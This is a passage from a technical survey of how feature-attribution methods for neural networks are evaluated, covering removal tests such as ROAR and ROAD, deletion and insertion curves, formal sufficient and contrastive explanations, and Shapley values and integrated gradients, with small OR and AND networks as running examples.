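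By this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine gradients from several noisy copies of an image did much better. A serious limitation of the test is that the retrained network is not the one whose output we wanted to explain. In the copied-feature example, a network retrained without x1 would use x2 instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would class x1 as dispensable, even though it was the only feature the original network used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and they suggest looking for a sudden drop as the share of removed features rises.

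Retraining can also teach the network to use the location of the removed features as a clue. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) describes a task in which a network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, and the test covers it in grey. The retrained network can get the answer from the position of the grey patch, so accuracy stays high and the test gives the good method a bad score.

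They express this in terms of mutual information. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels the test removed, and x' the altered image. Then

I(x'; C) = I(C; x' | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x').

The test should measure the information in the remaining pixels, I(C; x' | M), but the mask's own information about the class, I(C; M), also affects the result. If the removed pixels have a colour that appears nowhere else, anyone can read the mask from the altered image, and the term that could offset this leak, I(C; M | x'), is zero.

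Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the mask hard to detect by estimating the missing pixels from the remaining ones and adding noise. With this replacement, they found they could skip retraining with little change in the results, which saved up to 99 percent of the computation. The rankings of attribution methods also became more consistent. Earlier tests often gave contradictory rankings depending on whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first.

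Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, chose ROAD to evaluate explanations of traffic-sign classifiers because it avoids both unfamiliar inputs and retraining. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; 2026 workshop version) reports that ROAR has a bias related to the blurriness of attribution maps and that this bias persists in ROAD, so a good ROAD score may partly reflect how smooth a map is.

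*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the network only once, without using any attribution method, on inputs with random parts missing so that it adapts to gaps. The test then removes a random selection of the features that a method ranked as important, and never more than were missing during fine-tuning. If that limit is 10 percent of a 1,000-pixel image and a method marks 400 pixels as important, a test that would otherwise remove 200 of them removes 100.

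The F-Fidelity paper checks its test by adding increasing amounts of random error to good attribution methods, so the correct ranking is known in advance. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier tests did. The ordinary removal test sometimes scored completely random attributions above ones that matched the known answer. As with ROAR, though, F-Fidelity's scores describe an altered network. Fine-tuning changes the network less than training from scratch, but a network that has learned to handle missing features may rely on different features from one that hasn't.

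### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common tests of attribution methods for images don't retrain at all. *RISE* (2018) introduced a pair of them, called deletion and insertion. For deletion, we replace the features one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and record the probability of the original class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which for d features is

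(1/d) Σ f(x with its i highest-ranked features replaced), for i = 1 to d.

A low deletion score is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from an image with every feature replaced, usually by blurring, and restores the features in the same order, so a high score is good.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives the example of an albatross photograph with a deletion score of 0.27. One can interpret this score to mean that the network stops recognizing the bird once about 27 percent of the pixels are removed. This interpretation is exact only if the predicted probability stays at 1 until that point and then drops straight to 0.

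For the small networks at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of 0 for both tests, the scores of three rankings are:

| Ranking, highest first | OR deletion | OR insertion | AND deletion | AND insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The top ranking is correct for both networks, and it gets the best score in every column. Unlike single removals, deletion can show that x2 matters more than x3 in the OR network, because it also removes x1 and x2 together. Insertion can't show this, since x1 alone restores the full output. In the AND network, deletion can't separate x2 from x3, because removing x1 alone brings the output to zero.

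Both scores depend on the replacement. In a study that appeared online in December 2025, Picard and colleagues calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated this with different baselines, including noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and versions that keep only some of the image's spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed a good deal from one baseline to another.

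They prove that the replacement can affect which ranking gets the best deletion score even in a linear model, where feature i contributes wi xi to the output. If the replacement is zero, the best ranking depends on the contributions wi xi. If the replacement adds random noise to the feature, the best ranking depends only on the weights wi. In the model of two investments, one investment made the larger contribution and the other had the steeper slope, so the first would rank higher with the zero replacement and the second would rank higher with added noise.

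The insertion ranking was much more stable across baselines, but for a bad reason. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas about 80 percent of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion starts from an image with no real content, so methods score well mainly by quickly restoring something the network can recognize.

Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information without producing strange images. They measured information by the strength of the network's class scores, and strangeness by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. None of the existing baselines did well on both measures, and those that removed more information also pushed the images further from the training data. In most cases, the network still confidently assigned a class even to an image made entirely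 of baseline.

Their own baseline is an image optimized so that every unit in the network's second-to-last layer is zero. It gave a better trade-off than the others but did not eliminate it. The image also differs between networks, so comparing two networks this way requires two different definitions of absence.

### Training for the curves and regenerating the input

If a good attribution is one with a low deletion score and a high insertion score, one can train a system to produce such attributions. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a second network to rank pixels using the internal activity of the network being explained. During training, they keep a random number of top-ranked pixels, replace the rest with black, blur or noise, and adjust the second network to raise the probability of the original class.

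They tested it on four image classifiers with 1,000 photographs and measured quality as the insertion score minus the deletion score. Their method averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for the method from *RISE*, 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.294 for plain gradients. It ranked first on three of the classifiers and fifth on the other. It was also about 3,000 times faster than the *RISE* method, because the second network predicts the ranking in one pass.

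The scores still depended on the replacement. For one classifier, the new method scored 0.466 with black pixels and 0.261 with blur. It stayed ahead of the two methods that Møller and colleagues compared it with for all three kinds of replacement, and they describe the ranking as stable. However, Picard and colleagues tested the same combined score on 12 methods and 10 baselines and found that the ranking changed. Training a method on the measure used to evaluate it is also risky, because the method may learn the quirks of the replacements as well as what matters to the classifier. Møller and colleagues acknowledge in their title that the result is for people who already accept the measure.

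Another approach is to regenerate the whole input with some of its content missing. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) applies this to systems that look for crimes and accidents in security footage. These systems take numerical features of a video as input instead of its pixels. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise, rebuilds the features from a noisy copy, guided by a graph of the video's agents, actions and outcomes. The method compares the detector's score for features rebuilt with the complete graph to its score for features rebuilt with part of the graph missing. Because both versions are regenerated, the effect of regeneration itself on the scores mostly cancels out.

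Researchers tested six detectors without retraining them. Removing the chains of events that led to an outcome changed every detector's score far more than removing the same number of random items from the graph. Both removals shifted the features by about the same amount, so a larger disturbance alone can't explain the difference.

But the generator can also create the contrast it is supposed to measure. When the researchers trained it to make the altered versions differ from the originals, the detectors' scores tracked how far the features had moved rather than what content was missing. They therefore trained the final generator only to reconstruct its input. They kept a similar objective in the graph encoder, and without it the targeted and random removals had indistinguishable effects. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev therefore interpret the score change as dependence on the content that the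 graph controls, rather than as the effect of removing a concept from the video.

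## Sets of features that fix or flip the output

Logical criteria cover all the values a feature could take, so they don't require choosing a replacement value. They pick out the sets of features that guarantee the output and the sets that can change it.

### Two kinds of set

Let x be the input and S a set of features. S guarantees the output if

f(z) = f(x) for every input z with zS = xS.

A set of features S guarantees the output if the output stays the same as long as the features in S keep their present values, whatever the others are. The set of all features does this trivially. A sufficient reason, which many computer scientists call an abductive explanation, is a set that guarantees the output but would stop doing so if we removed any of its members. It is much like what remains after Strevens's removal procedure.

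A set Y can flip the output if

f(z) ≠ f(x) for some input z that differs from x only in features from Y.

A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can flip the output when they vary and the rest stay fixed, provided no smaller subset of them can do so. A sufficient reason instead holds a few features fixed while the rest vary. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes sufficient reasons with the phrase "selected things being equal" and contrastive explanations with "all other things being equal".

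Here f(x) is the class the network outputs. For numerical outputs, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) treats two values as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen amount.

A feature is formally relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, formally necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. Capdevielle and Cifuentes illustrate this with their five-feature classifier, which computes "x4 and x5" when x2 is 1 and "x3 or x4" when x2 is 0. It accepts the input (0, 0, 1, 1, 0).

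If x2 and x3 keep their values, or x2 and x4 do, the classifier accepts the input whatever the other three features are. Fixing x2 alone does not guarantee acceptance, because x3 and x4 could both become 0. Leaving x2 free does not guarantee it either, because x2 could become 1, and the classifier would then reject the input while x5 is 0. The sufficient reasons are therefore {x2, x3} and {x2, x4}, which makes x2 formally necessary, while x3 and x4 are formally relevant but not necessary.

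The other two features, x1 and x5, are irrelevant at this input. x1 is irrelevant at every input because it never affects the output. But x5 is relevant at some other inputs, such as (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), where {x4, x5} is a sufficient reason.

A contrastive explanation does not include the new values that would flip the output. If {income} is a contrastive explanation for a declined applicant, some other income would have led to approval, but it could be implausibly high. The explanation also omits which other features must keep their values, as Ignatiev and colleagues show with the function "(x1 and x2) or x3", which gives 0 at (1, 0, 0). Both {x2} and {x3} are contrastive explanations there. Changing x3 to 1 makes the output 1 whatever the other two are, but changing x2 to 1 works only while x1 stays at 1. They therefore define a stronger kind of explanation, which lists the new values and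 the features that must stay the same for the change to work.

### The duality between them

The two kinds of set determine each other. If S does not guarantee the output, then some change to the features outside S flips it, so a contrastive explanation lies wholly outside S. Conversely, if such an explanation exists, fixing S cannot prevent the flip. So S guarantees the output exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Such a set is called a hitting set, and the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. Létoffé and colleagues trace the idea to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

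In the five-feature example, we can find the contrastive explanations from the classifier's four conditions. To make it reject, we have to break at least one condition, which means changing every part of it that is true at the input. The true parts involve these features:

| Condition | Features in its true parts at (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|
| x1 or not x2 or x5 | x2 |
| x2 or x3 or x4 | x3, x4 |
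| not x2 or x4 or not x5 | x2, x4, x5 |
| not x1 or not x2 or x5 | x1, x2 |

The bottom two sets contain {x2}, so they aren't minimal. That leaves {x2} and {x3, x4} as the contrastive explanations. A set that shares a feature with each of them must contain x2 and at least one of x3 and x4. The minimal sets that do this are {x2, x3} and {x2, x4}, which are the two sufficient reasons.

The duality also implies that a feature i is formally necessary, meaning that every sufficient reason includes it, exactly when changing i alone can change the output. This is because a sufficient reason can omit i exactly when the other features together guarantee the output. Checking for formal necessity is therefore the leave-one-out test with every possible replacement value instead of just one.

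A feature is formally relevant exactly when it belongs to a contrastive explanation, meaning that it can help to flip the output as part of a minimal set of changes. Suppose feature i belongs to a sufficient reason S. Some contrastive explanation must meet S only at i, because otherwise S would still be a hitting set without i and so would not be minimal. The same argument in reverse shows that every feature in a contrastive explanation belongs to a sufficient reason. It follows that a feature relevant at some input is also useful in Capdevielle and Cifuentes's sense, since undoing its part of such a minimal change restores the original output.

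### Verdicts on the small networks

At the test input (1, 1, 1), with each feature restricted to 0 or 1, the criteria give:

| | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reasons | {x1} and {x2} | {x1, x2} |
| Contrastive explanations | {x1, x2} | {x1} and {x2} |
| Formally relevant | x1, x2 | x1, x2 |
| Formally necessary | none | x1, x2 |
| Irrelevant | x3 | x3 |

Unlike the gradient and the leave-one-out effect, formal relevance separates x1 and x2 from x3 in the OR network at this very input.

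These results depend on the range of values the inputs can take. With x1 fixed at 1, the OR network computes 1 − ReLU(−x2), which is 1 whenever x2 ≥ 0. If x2 could be −1, the output would be 0, so {x1} would no longer be a sufficient reason.

An auditor who looks at only one sufficient reason can miss discrimination. In McDonnell's loan example, {contract length} and {ethnicity} are each a sufficient reason for the rejection, like {x1} and {x2} in the OR network. To find the discrimination, the auditor has to check whether ethnicity is formally relevant, which means considering all the sufficient reasons.

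Relevance and necessity are yes-or-no properties, but one can turn them into a score. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes formal feature attribution, which is the share of sufficient reasons that contain a feature. In the OR network, x1 and x2 score 0.5 each, and in the AND network they score 1 each. In the five-feature example, x2 scores 1, while x3 and x4 score 0.5 each. Computing the score requires counting sufficient reasons, and Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that counting those that contain a given feature is intractable in general, even for decision trees.

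### Finding one sufficient reason

Adding features to a set that guarantees the output can't break the guarantee. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) explain in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* that because of this property, called monotonicity, we can confirm that a set is minimal by trying to remove its members one at a time instead of checking every subset.

This leads to a simple deletion algorithm:

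1. Fix every feature at its present value.
2. Take the next feature and let it vary, along with all the features already freed.
3. If the output is still guaranteed, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Repeat until every feature has had a turn.

One pass is enough. A feature that we couldn't free early on can't become free later, because by then even fewer features are fixed.

The set the algorithm returns depends on the order in which it tests the features. In the OR network at (1, 1, 1), suppose it tests x1 first. The output stays at 1 because x2 is still fixed at 1, so the algorithm frees x1. It then keeps x2 fixed, because freeing x2 as well would allow the input (0, 0, 1), which changes the output. Finally, it frees x3 and returns {x2}. If it tests x2 first, it returns {x1}. We can't avoid this dependence on order by testing each feature separately and freeing all that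 pass, because x1 and x2 both pass on their own, but the output is not guaranteed when both are free.

The order can also affect the size of the result. *ExplAIner* (2026) has an example with four features in which the sufficient reasons are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3, x4}. Trying to remove x2 first leads to the larger set, and trying to remove x3 first leads to the smaller one. Both are minimal, since no feature can be removed from either without making it insufficient, but only {x1, x2} is the smallest possible. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), most methods for neural networks find only a minimal set, and which one they find can depend strongly on the order. It would be sensible to start with the least important features, but Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, point out that this is circular, because we need the explanation to learn which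 features those are.

For neural networks, the algorithm uses a verifier to check whether the output is guaranteed. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a given region. A typical one computes a lower bound on the margin between the score of the current class and that of the highest-scoring other class. If the bound is above zero throughout the region, the guarantee holds. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, with a particular ReLU active in one and inactive in the other, and computes tighter bounds for each. The number of cases can double with each split. Meanwhile, the verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that the network assigns to a different class.

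### What is easy and what is hard to compute

Huang and colleagues show that we can decide whether a feature is formally necessary with a single check of whether the remaining features guarantee the output. Capdevielle and Cifuentes simplify this to running the model once for each value of the feature, with everything else fixed, and seeing whether the output ever changes. This works for any model we can run, including a neural network, as long as the feature has a limited number of values. A pixel with 256 grey levels takes 255 runs besides the original one, so testing all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit takes about 200,000. The method fails in general for a feature that can take any real value, but it still works for decision trees, because only the intervals between their thresholds matter.

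Deciding whether a feature is relevant is much harder. To show that a feature is formally relevant, we have to find a set of features that guarantees the output but stops doing so when that feature is removed, and the number of candidate sets doubles with every additional feature. Huang and colleagues prove that this is hard even for some models whose guarantees are easy to check. One such model is a monotonic classifier, which never moves to a lower class when a feature increases. To check a guarantee, we can run the model with the features outside the set at their lowest values, then at their highest, and see whether the class is the same. Deciding relevance for these classifiers is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to verify.

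For neural networks, even verifying a proposed solution is hard. That puts several problems in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, review results by Barceló and colleagues on finding the smallest sets. Together with the results on single features, they give this picture:

| Task for one input | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
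| Decide whether a feature is formally necessary | easy | easy if it has few possible values |
| Decide whether a feature is formally relevant | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Find the smallest contrastive explanation | easy | NP-hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |

(The entry for relevance in neural networks follows from a hardness proof for logical formulas, which a ReLU network can imitate.)

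The difficulty comes from interactions between features, which some networks lack. A neural additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds up the results, so we can work out the largest drop in the output each feature could cause on its own. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this structure to find provably minimal explanations in a logarithmic number of rounds of verifier calls. It reports that the same task takes exponentially many calls for a standard network.

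### How far the methods reach on real networks

In practice, verifiers have to stop after a set time, so an explanation can include features it doesn't need. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) runs the deletion algorithm on a small breast-cancer classifier with nine features. The algorithm frees x1 to x5 and keeps x6 because the verifier finds a counterexample. The verifier runs out of time on x7, so the algorithm keeps it to be safe. It then frees x8 and keeps x9 after another timeout. The resulting set, {x6, x7, x9}, guarantees the output, but x7 and x9 may not be needed.

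They propose classing x7 as unknown and letting it keep varying. The verifier then finds counterexamples for both x8 and x9. The new set is larger, but it separates three features shown to matter from one whose status is unknown.

The same change helps with much larger networks. One network for handwritten digits has about 230,000 ReLUs. The ordinary method took about four hours per explanation, which contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average, and the verifier never found a counterexample. The new method took 74 minutes, and its explanations contained 457 pixels on average. The verifier found a counterexample for 207 of these, and 249 were unknown. These averages cover only three images because each takes so long.

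Boumazouza and colleagues speed up the search by freeing many pixels at once. Their method computes an upper limit on how far each pixel could reduce the margin, then frees pixels together for as long as the sum of these limits can't use up the margin. Because it adds up the worst cases, it avoids the mistake of freeing two pixels that are harmless separately but not together. An exact method called VeriX+ then removes any pixels that remain unnecessarily. Compared with VeriX+ alone, the average results were:

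| Network | VeriX+ alone | With the batch method first |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 seconds | 224 features, 14 seconds |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 seconds | 114 features, 34 seconds |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 seconds | 333 features, 9 seconds |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 seconds | 322 features, 138 seconds |

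The explanations became smaller for three of the four networks. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image classifier, on small colour photographs. The exact step isn't feasible for a network like that, so the explanation guarantees the output but may include unnecessary pixels.

All these results use a much weaker guarantee than the original definition, because the pixels outside the explanation can move only a little from their present brightness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.05 in the digit experiments of Boumazouza and colleagues and 0.25 in those of De Palma and colleagues. Such a limit can completely change which features count as relevant. In the OR network at (1, 1, 1), if each feature can move by at most 0.05, x1 + x2 never falls below 1.9 and the output stays at 1. The empty set then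 guarantees the output, so no feature is formally relevant. Explanations of this kind show which pixels have to stay fixed for a prediction to withstand small disturbances, not which pixels are enough to produce it.

Another way to reduce the computation is to use fewer, larger features. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for minimal sets of nameable concepts instead of pixels. This makes the search more manageable and the results easier to read, but it relies on a second model to link images to concepts.

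### Impossible inputs and oversized sets

A sufficient reason must fix the output for every combination of the other features' values, including impossible ones. Suppose a hospital's model refers patients to the maternity ward if their record says they are female and pregnant. For a pregnant woman, the only sufficient reason is {sex, pregnancy}, because the definition also covers pregnant men, whom the model would not refer. If we rule them out, {pregnancy} is enough and sex becomes irrelevant.

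One reply is to add constraints that exclude impossible inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues list several studies that do this, including one that extracts the constraints from data. Létoffé and colleagues describe a simpler version that considers only the inputs in a sample, such as the training data. S then guarantees the output if every input in the sample that matches x on S has the same output as x. This is quick to check even for a large network.

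Both versions have the same drawback as conditional replacement. In the copied-feature example, where the model uses only x1, {x1} is the only sufficient reason over all combinations. Over the inputs that actually occur, {x2} is also a sufficient reason, so x2 becomes formally relevant even though the model ignores it, and x1 is no longer necessary. A sample can also make a set look sufficient by accident. For example, a social security number looks sufficient in a table of patients because each patient has a different one.

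Requiring that the output never change can also make the sets very large. Suppose a lender runs 20 checks and approves anyone who passes at least 10. For an applicant who passes them all, every sufficient reason contains 10 checks. But if applicants pass each check half the time, independently of the others, fixing just 5 passes makes approval 94 percent likely.

Bassan and colleagues describe the probabilistic definition that many researchers have adopted in response. S is a δ-sufficient reason if

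P(f(z) = f(x) | zS = xS) ≥ δ,

where z comes from a chosen distribution over inputs. With δ = 0.9, five checks are enough for the applicant above. With δ = 1, the definition is essentially the original one, restricted to inputs that can occur. There is a matching definition for contrastive explanations, which requires the output to change with probability at least δ when the features in the set vary.

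The choice of δ can change the logic of an explanation as well as its size. Suppose all inputs to the small networks are equally likely. In the AND network, fixing either input to 1 gives a probability of 0.5 that the output is 1. So with δ = 0.5, {x1} and {x2} are each sufficient, and these are the same sets that the strict definition gives for the OR network. In the OR network, the output is 1 with probability 0.75 with nothing fixed, so for any δ up to 0.75 the empty set is sufficient and no feature is relevant.

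The probabilistic definition also loses monotonicity, so fixing more features can make the output less likely to stay the same. Consider the function "x1 or not x2" at (1, 1), where the output is 1. If both features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the output is 1 with probability 0.75 when we fix nothing, but only 0.5 when we fix x2 = 1. The deletion algorithm can therefore return a larger set than necessary. Suppose δ = 0.7 and it tries freeing x1 first. With only x2 fixed, the probability is 0.5, so it keeps x1. It then frees x2 and returns {x1}, although the empty set would have been enough. Bassan and colleagues report that finding a minimal δ-sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, for which the strict version is easy.

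They prove that the difficulty goes away when we average over all inputs to get a global explanation. In the same example, fixing nothing preserves the output with an average probability of 0.625, and fixing x2 raises this to 0.75. Fixing more features never lowers this average probability, so the deletion algorithm works again. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, the algorithm finds a minimal global explanation in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network. However, a global explanation doesn't identify which features fixed one particular decision.

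### Approximate sufficiency and necessity

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) goes further and replaces the yes-or-no guarantee with an average. Let v(S) again be the expected output when we keep only S, now for any reference distribution. Then S is

- ε-sufficient if v(S) is within ε of f(x)
- ε-necessary if the expected output after removing S is within ε of v(∅), the average with nothing kept.

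A sufficient set thus preserves the output by itself, while removing a necessary set leaves a prediction no better informed than the average. For the small networks at (1, 1, 1), with equally likely inputs as the reference distribution, the distances from perfect sufficiency and perfect necessity are:

| Set | OR, sufficiency | OR, necessity | AND, sufficiency | AND, necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
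| {x1} | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| {x1, x2} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, {x1} is equally far from being necessary in both networks, although x1 is formally necessary only in the AND network. The formal definition requires only that changing x1 can change the output, while the 2024 definition requires that removing x1 return the expected output to the average. Removing x1 doesn't do this in the AND network, because x2 = 1 still raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5.

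The paper argues that a small set of either kind can give an incomplete picture. In the OR network, {x1} is perfectly sufficient, yet removing it leaves x2 to produce the same output. It therefore proposes to look for a set of limited size that minimizes

α × (distance from sufficiency) + (1 − α) × (distance from necessity),

with α between 0 and 1. For any α strictly between them, {x1, x2} gets a perfect score in the OR network and {x1} doesn't, so the search returns both of the redundant features if the size limit allows two.

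Part of the duality survives in this setting. If ε is less than half the distance between f(x) and the average, a sufficient set and a necessary set must share at least one feature, provided that the sufficient set stays sufficient when we add features to it. Suppose they shared none. Removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient set in place, so the expected output would be within ε of f(x). It would also be within ε of the average, because the necessary set is gone, and ε is too small for both to be true. Monotonicity guaranteed under the strict definition that a sufficient set stays sufficient when we add features, but this can fail here.

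The reference distribution again raises the problem of choosing a replacement. For example, if x1 always equals x2 in the data, conditional replacement makes {x1} perfectly sufficient in the AND network.

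## Averaging a feature's effect over many contexts

In the OR network, the effect of x1 depends on x2. For the input (1, 1, 1), removing x1 leaves the output at 1 if x2 is present but changes it to 0 if x2 has already been removed. The most widely used attribution methods measure a feature's effect in many such contexts and report an average.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For a model, the members are the features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. Suppose we start with no features and add them one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in v at the moment i arrives:

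φi = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For the OR network with a baseline of 0, v is 0 with no features present and 1 once x1 or x2 is added. Adding x1 raises v by 1 if x2 has not been added yet, which happens in half of the orders, and by 0 otherwise, so the Shapley value of x1 is 1/2. By the same reasoning, x2 gets 1/2 and x3 gets 0.

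SHAP, the package Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee released in 2017, defines v(S) as the expected output when only the features in S are kept, usually with marginal replacement. If absent features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the OR network's expected output is 3/4 with no features present and 1 once x1 or x2 is known. The first feature added therefore contributes 1/4 and the second contributes nothing, so each scores 1/8 when averaged over both orders. In the AND network, the first contributes 1/4 and the second 1/2, so each scores 3/8.

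The formula owes much of its appeal to a theorem of Shapley's. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, restate its four axioms for models:

- A feature that never changes v, whatever is already present, scores zero.
- Interchangeable features score alike.
- The scores sum to the difference between v with all features and v with none.
- If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

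Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. But they constrain only the scores for a given v, not the choice of v. In the copied-feature example, where the model uses x1 and ignores its copy x2, conditional replacement makes v rise when x2 is added first. Both features then score 1/4. This breaks no axiom, because x2 changes v even though it never changes f.

The axioms alone do little to determine how to score features, as a result about databases shows. In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) score the entries of a database by their responsibility for the answer to a query. The usual choice of v is 1 if a set of entries is enough to produce the answer and 0 otherwise. With this v, they find that only two of the four axioms translate into clearly desirable properties. They propose instead a rule that adds up a weight for each minimal sufficient set containing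 the entry. They prove that every rule of this kind is also a Shapley value, for another choice of v, so Shapley's theorem can be cited in support of either rule.

### Why the OR and AND networks can get the same scores

With a baseline of 0, x1 and x2 also score 1/2 each in the AND network, because the feature added second raises the output by 1 and the feature added first doesn't change it. The scores alone therefore don't distinguish a network that needs both features from one where either one alone is enough.

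Enouen and Liu give a second form of the formula that shows why the OR and AND networks get the same scores. It splits v into a part for each feature alone and a part for each group, where the group's part is whatever its smaller subsets don't account for. The Shapley value divides each group's part equally among its members. In the OR network, x1 and x2 contribute 1 each alone, and their joint part is −1 because together they produce 1 rather than 2. Each therefore scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. In the AND network, they contribute 0 alone and their joint part is 1, so each scores 0 + 1/2 = 1/2. The joint part is negative for redundancy and positive for synergy, but the scores don't show this because each combines a feature's own part with its share of the joint part.

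### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients in the same paper that argued for baselines. Instead of adding features one at a time, the method moves all of them together in a straight line from the baseline x' to the input x and adds up the slopes on the way:

IGi = (xi − x'i) ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x' + α(x − x')) dα, for α from 0 to 1.

All three features equal α along the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The OR network's output is 2α until α = 1/2 and then stays at 1, so its slopes with respect to x1 and x2 are 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Averaging these slopes gives x1 and x2 a score of 1/2 each. In the AND network, the slopes are 0 on the first half and 1 on the second, so both features again score 1/2. Integrated gradients avoids the saturation problem because it includes the part of the path where the output is still rising.

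Like the Shapley value, integrated gradients gives zero to a feature that the function ignores, and its scores sum to f(x) − f(x'), but the two methods can still assign different scores. The function x1 x2² gives the same outputs as the AND network whenever both features are 0 or 1, so with a baseline of 0 its Shapley values at (1, 1) are 1/2 each. Integrated gradients also uses the values between 0 and 1, and it assigns 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2. Whether x2 should get a higher score because it is squared depends on whether inputs such as (0.5, 0.5) are meaningful.

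In practice, the two methods differ in how much computation they need. An analyst can approximate the integral with a few dozen gradients, however many features there are. Bilodeau and colleagues used 20 steps. Computing exact Shapley values generally requires the network's output for all 2^d sets of the d features, so software usually estimates them from a sample of orders or sets.

### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

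One way to make that estimate is regression. Let zi be 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and fit

v(S) ≈ b + w1 z1 + ... + wd zd

to the outputs for many sets S. Enouen and Liu describe how the weights wi become exactly the Shapley values if the fit has to be perfect for the empty set and the full set, and every other set of size s counts in proportion to

1 / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)],

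where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. KernelSHAP, the most popular way to compute SHAP scores, fits this regression to a sample of sets.

ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a similar regression to find the parts of a prompt that a language model's answer depends on. It splits the supplied text into sources, such as sentences, deletes each one with probability one half, and measures how probable the original answer is given what remains. After repeating this with many random deletions, it fits the linear formula above to the log-odds of the answer. The fit minimizes the squared error plus a penalty proportional to |w1| + ... + |wd|, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. This builds in the assumption that an answer depends on only a few sources. If that assumption holds, the method can work with fewer runs than there are sources.

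Random deletion helps with repeated evidence, such as two passages that both mention the blue coating. A quarter of the random deletions remove both, which makes the answer much less probable. If we simplify the score to 1 when either passage is present and 0 otherwise, as in the OR network, the regression without a penalty gives each passage a weight of 1/2. With three such passages, each would get a weight of 1/4 but a Shapley value of 1/3. They differ because this regression doesn't require the weights to sum to the change in the output.

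The linear formula still fits such a case badly. With two passages, it predicts 1/4 when both are missing and 5/4 when both are present, but the true values are 0 and 1. A weight of zero also doesn't prove that a passage has no effect, because the penalty removes small effects too.

### A feature that fixes the output and scores zero

People often take a score near zero to mean that a feature had no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of the eligibility rules for cancer trials that drew this conclusion about rules with Shapley values close to zero.

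Létoffé and colleagues use a regression tree with two features to show that the inference can fail. Its output is 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, the output is 3/2 if x2 = 1 and −1/2 if x2 = 0. At the input (1, 1), the only sufficient reason is {x1}, so x1 is formally relevant and x2 is not. No change to x2 could alter the output there. With all four inputs equally likely, the expected outputs are:

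| Features present | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 | 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

If x1 is added first, it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1. If it is added after x2, it lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. The two changes cancel, so x1 scores 0. Adding x2 first raises the expected output by 1/2, and adding it second changes nothing, so x2 scores the average, 1/4.

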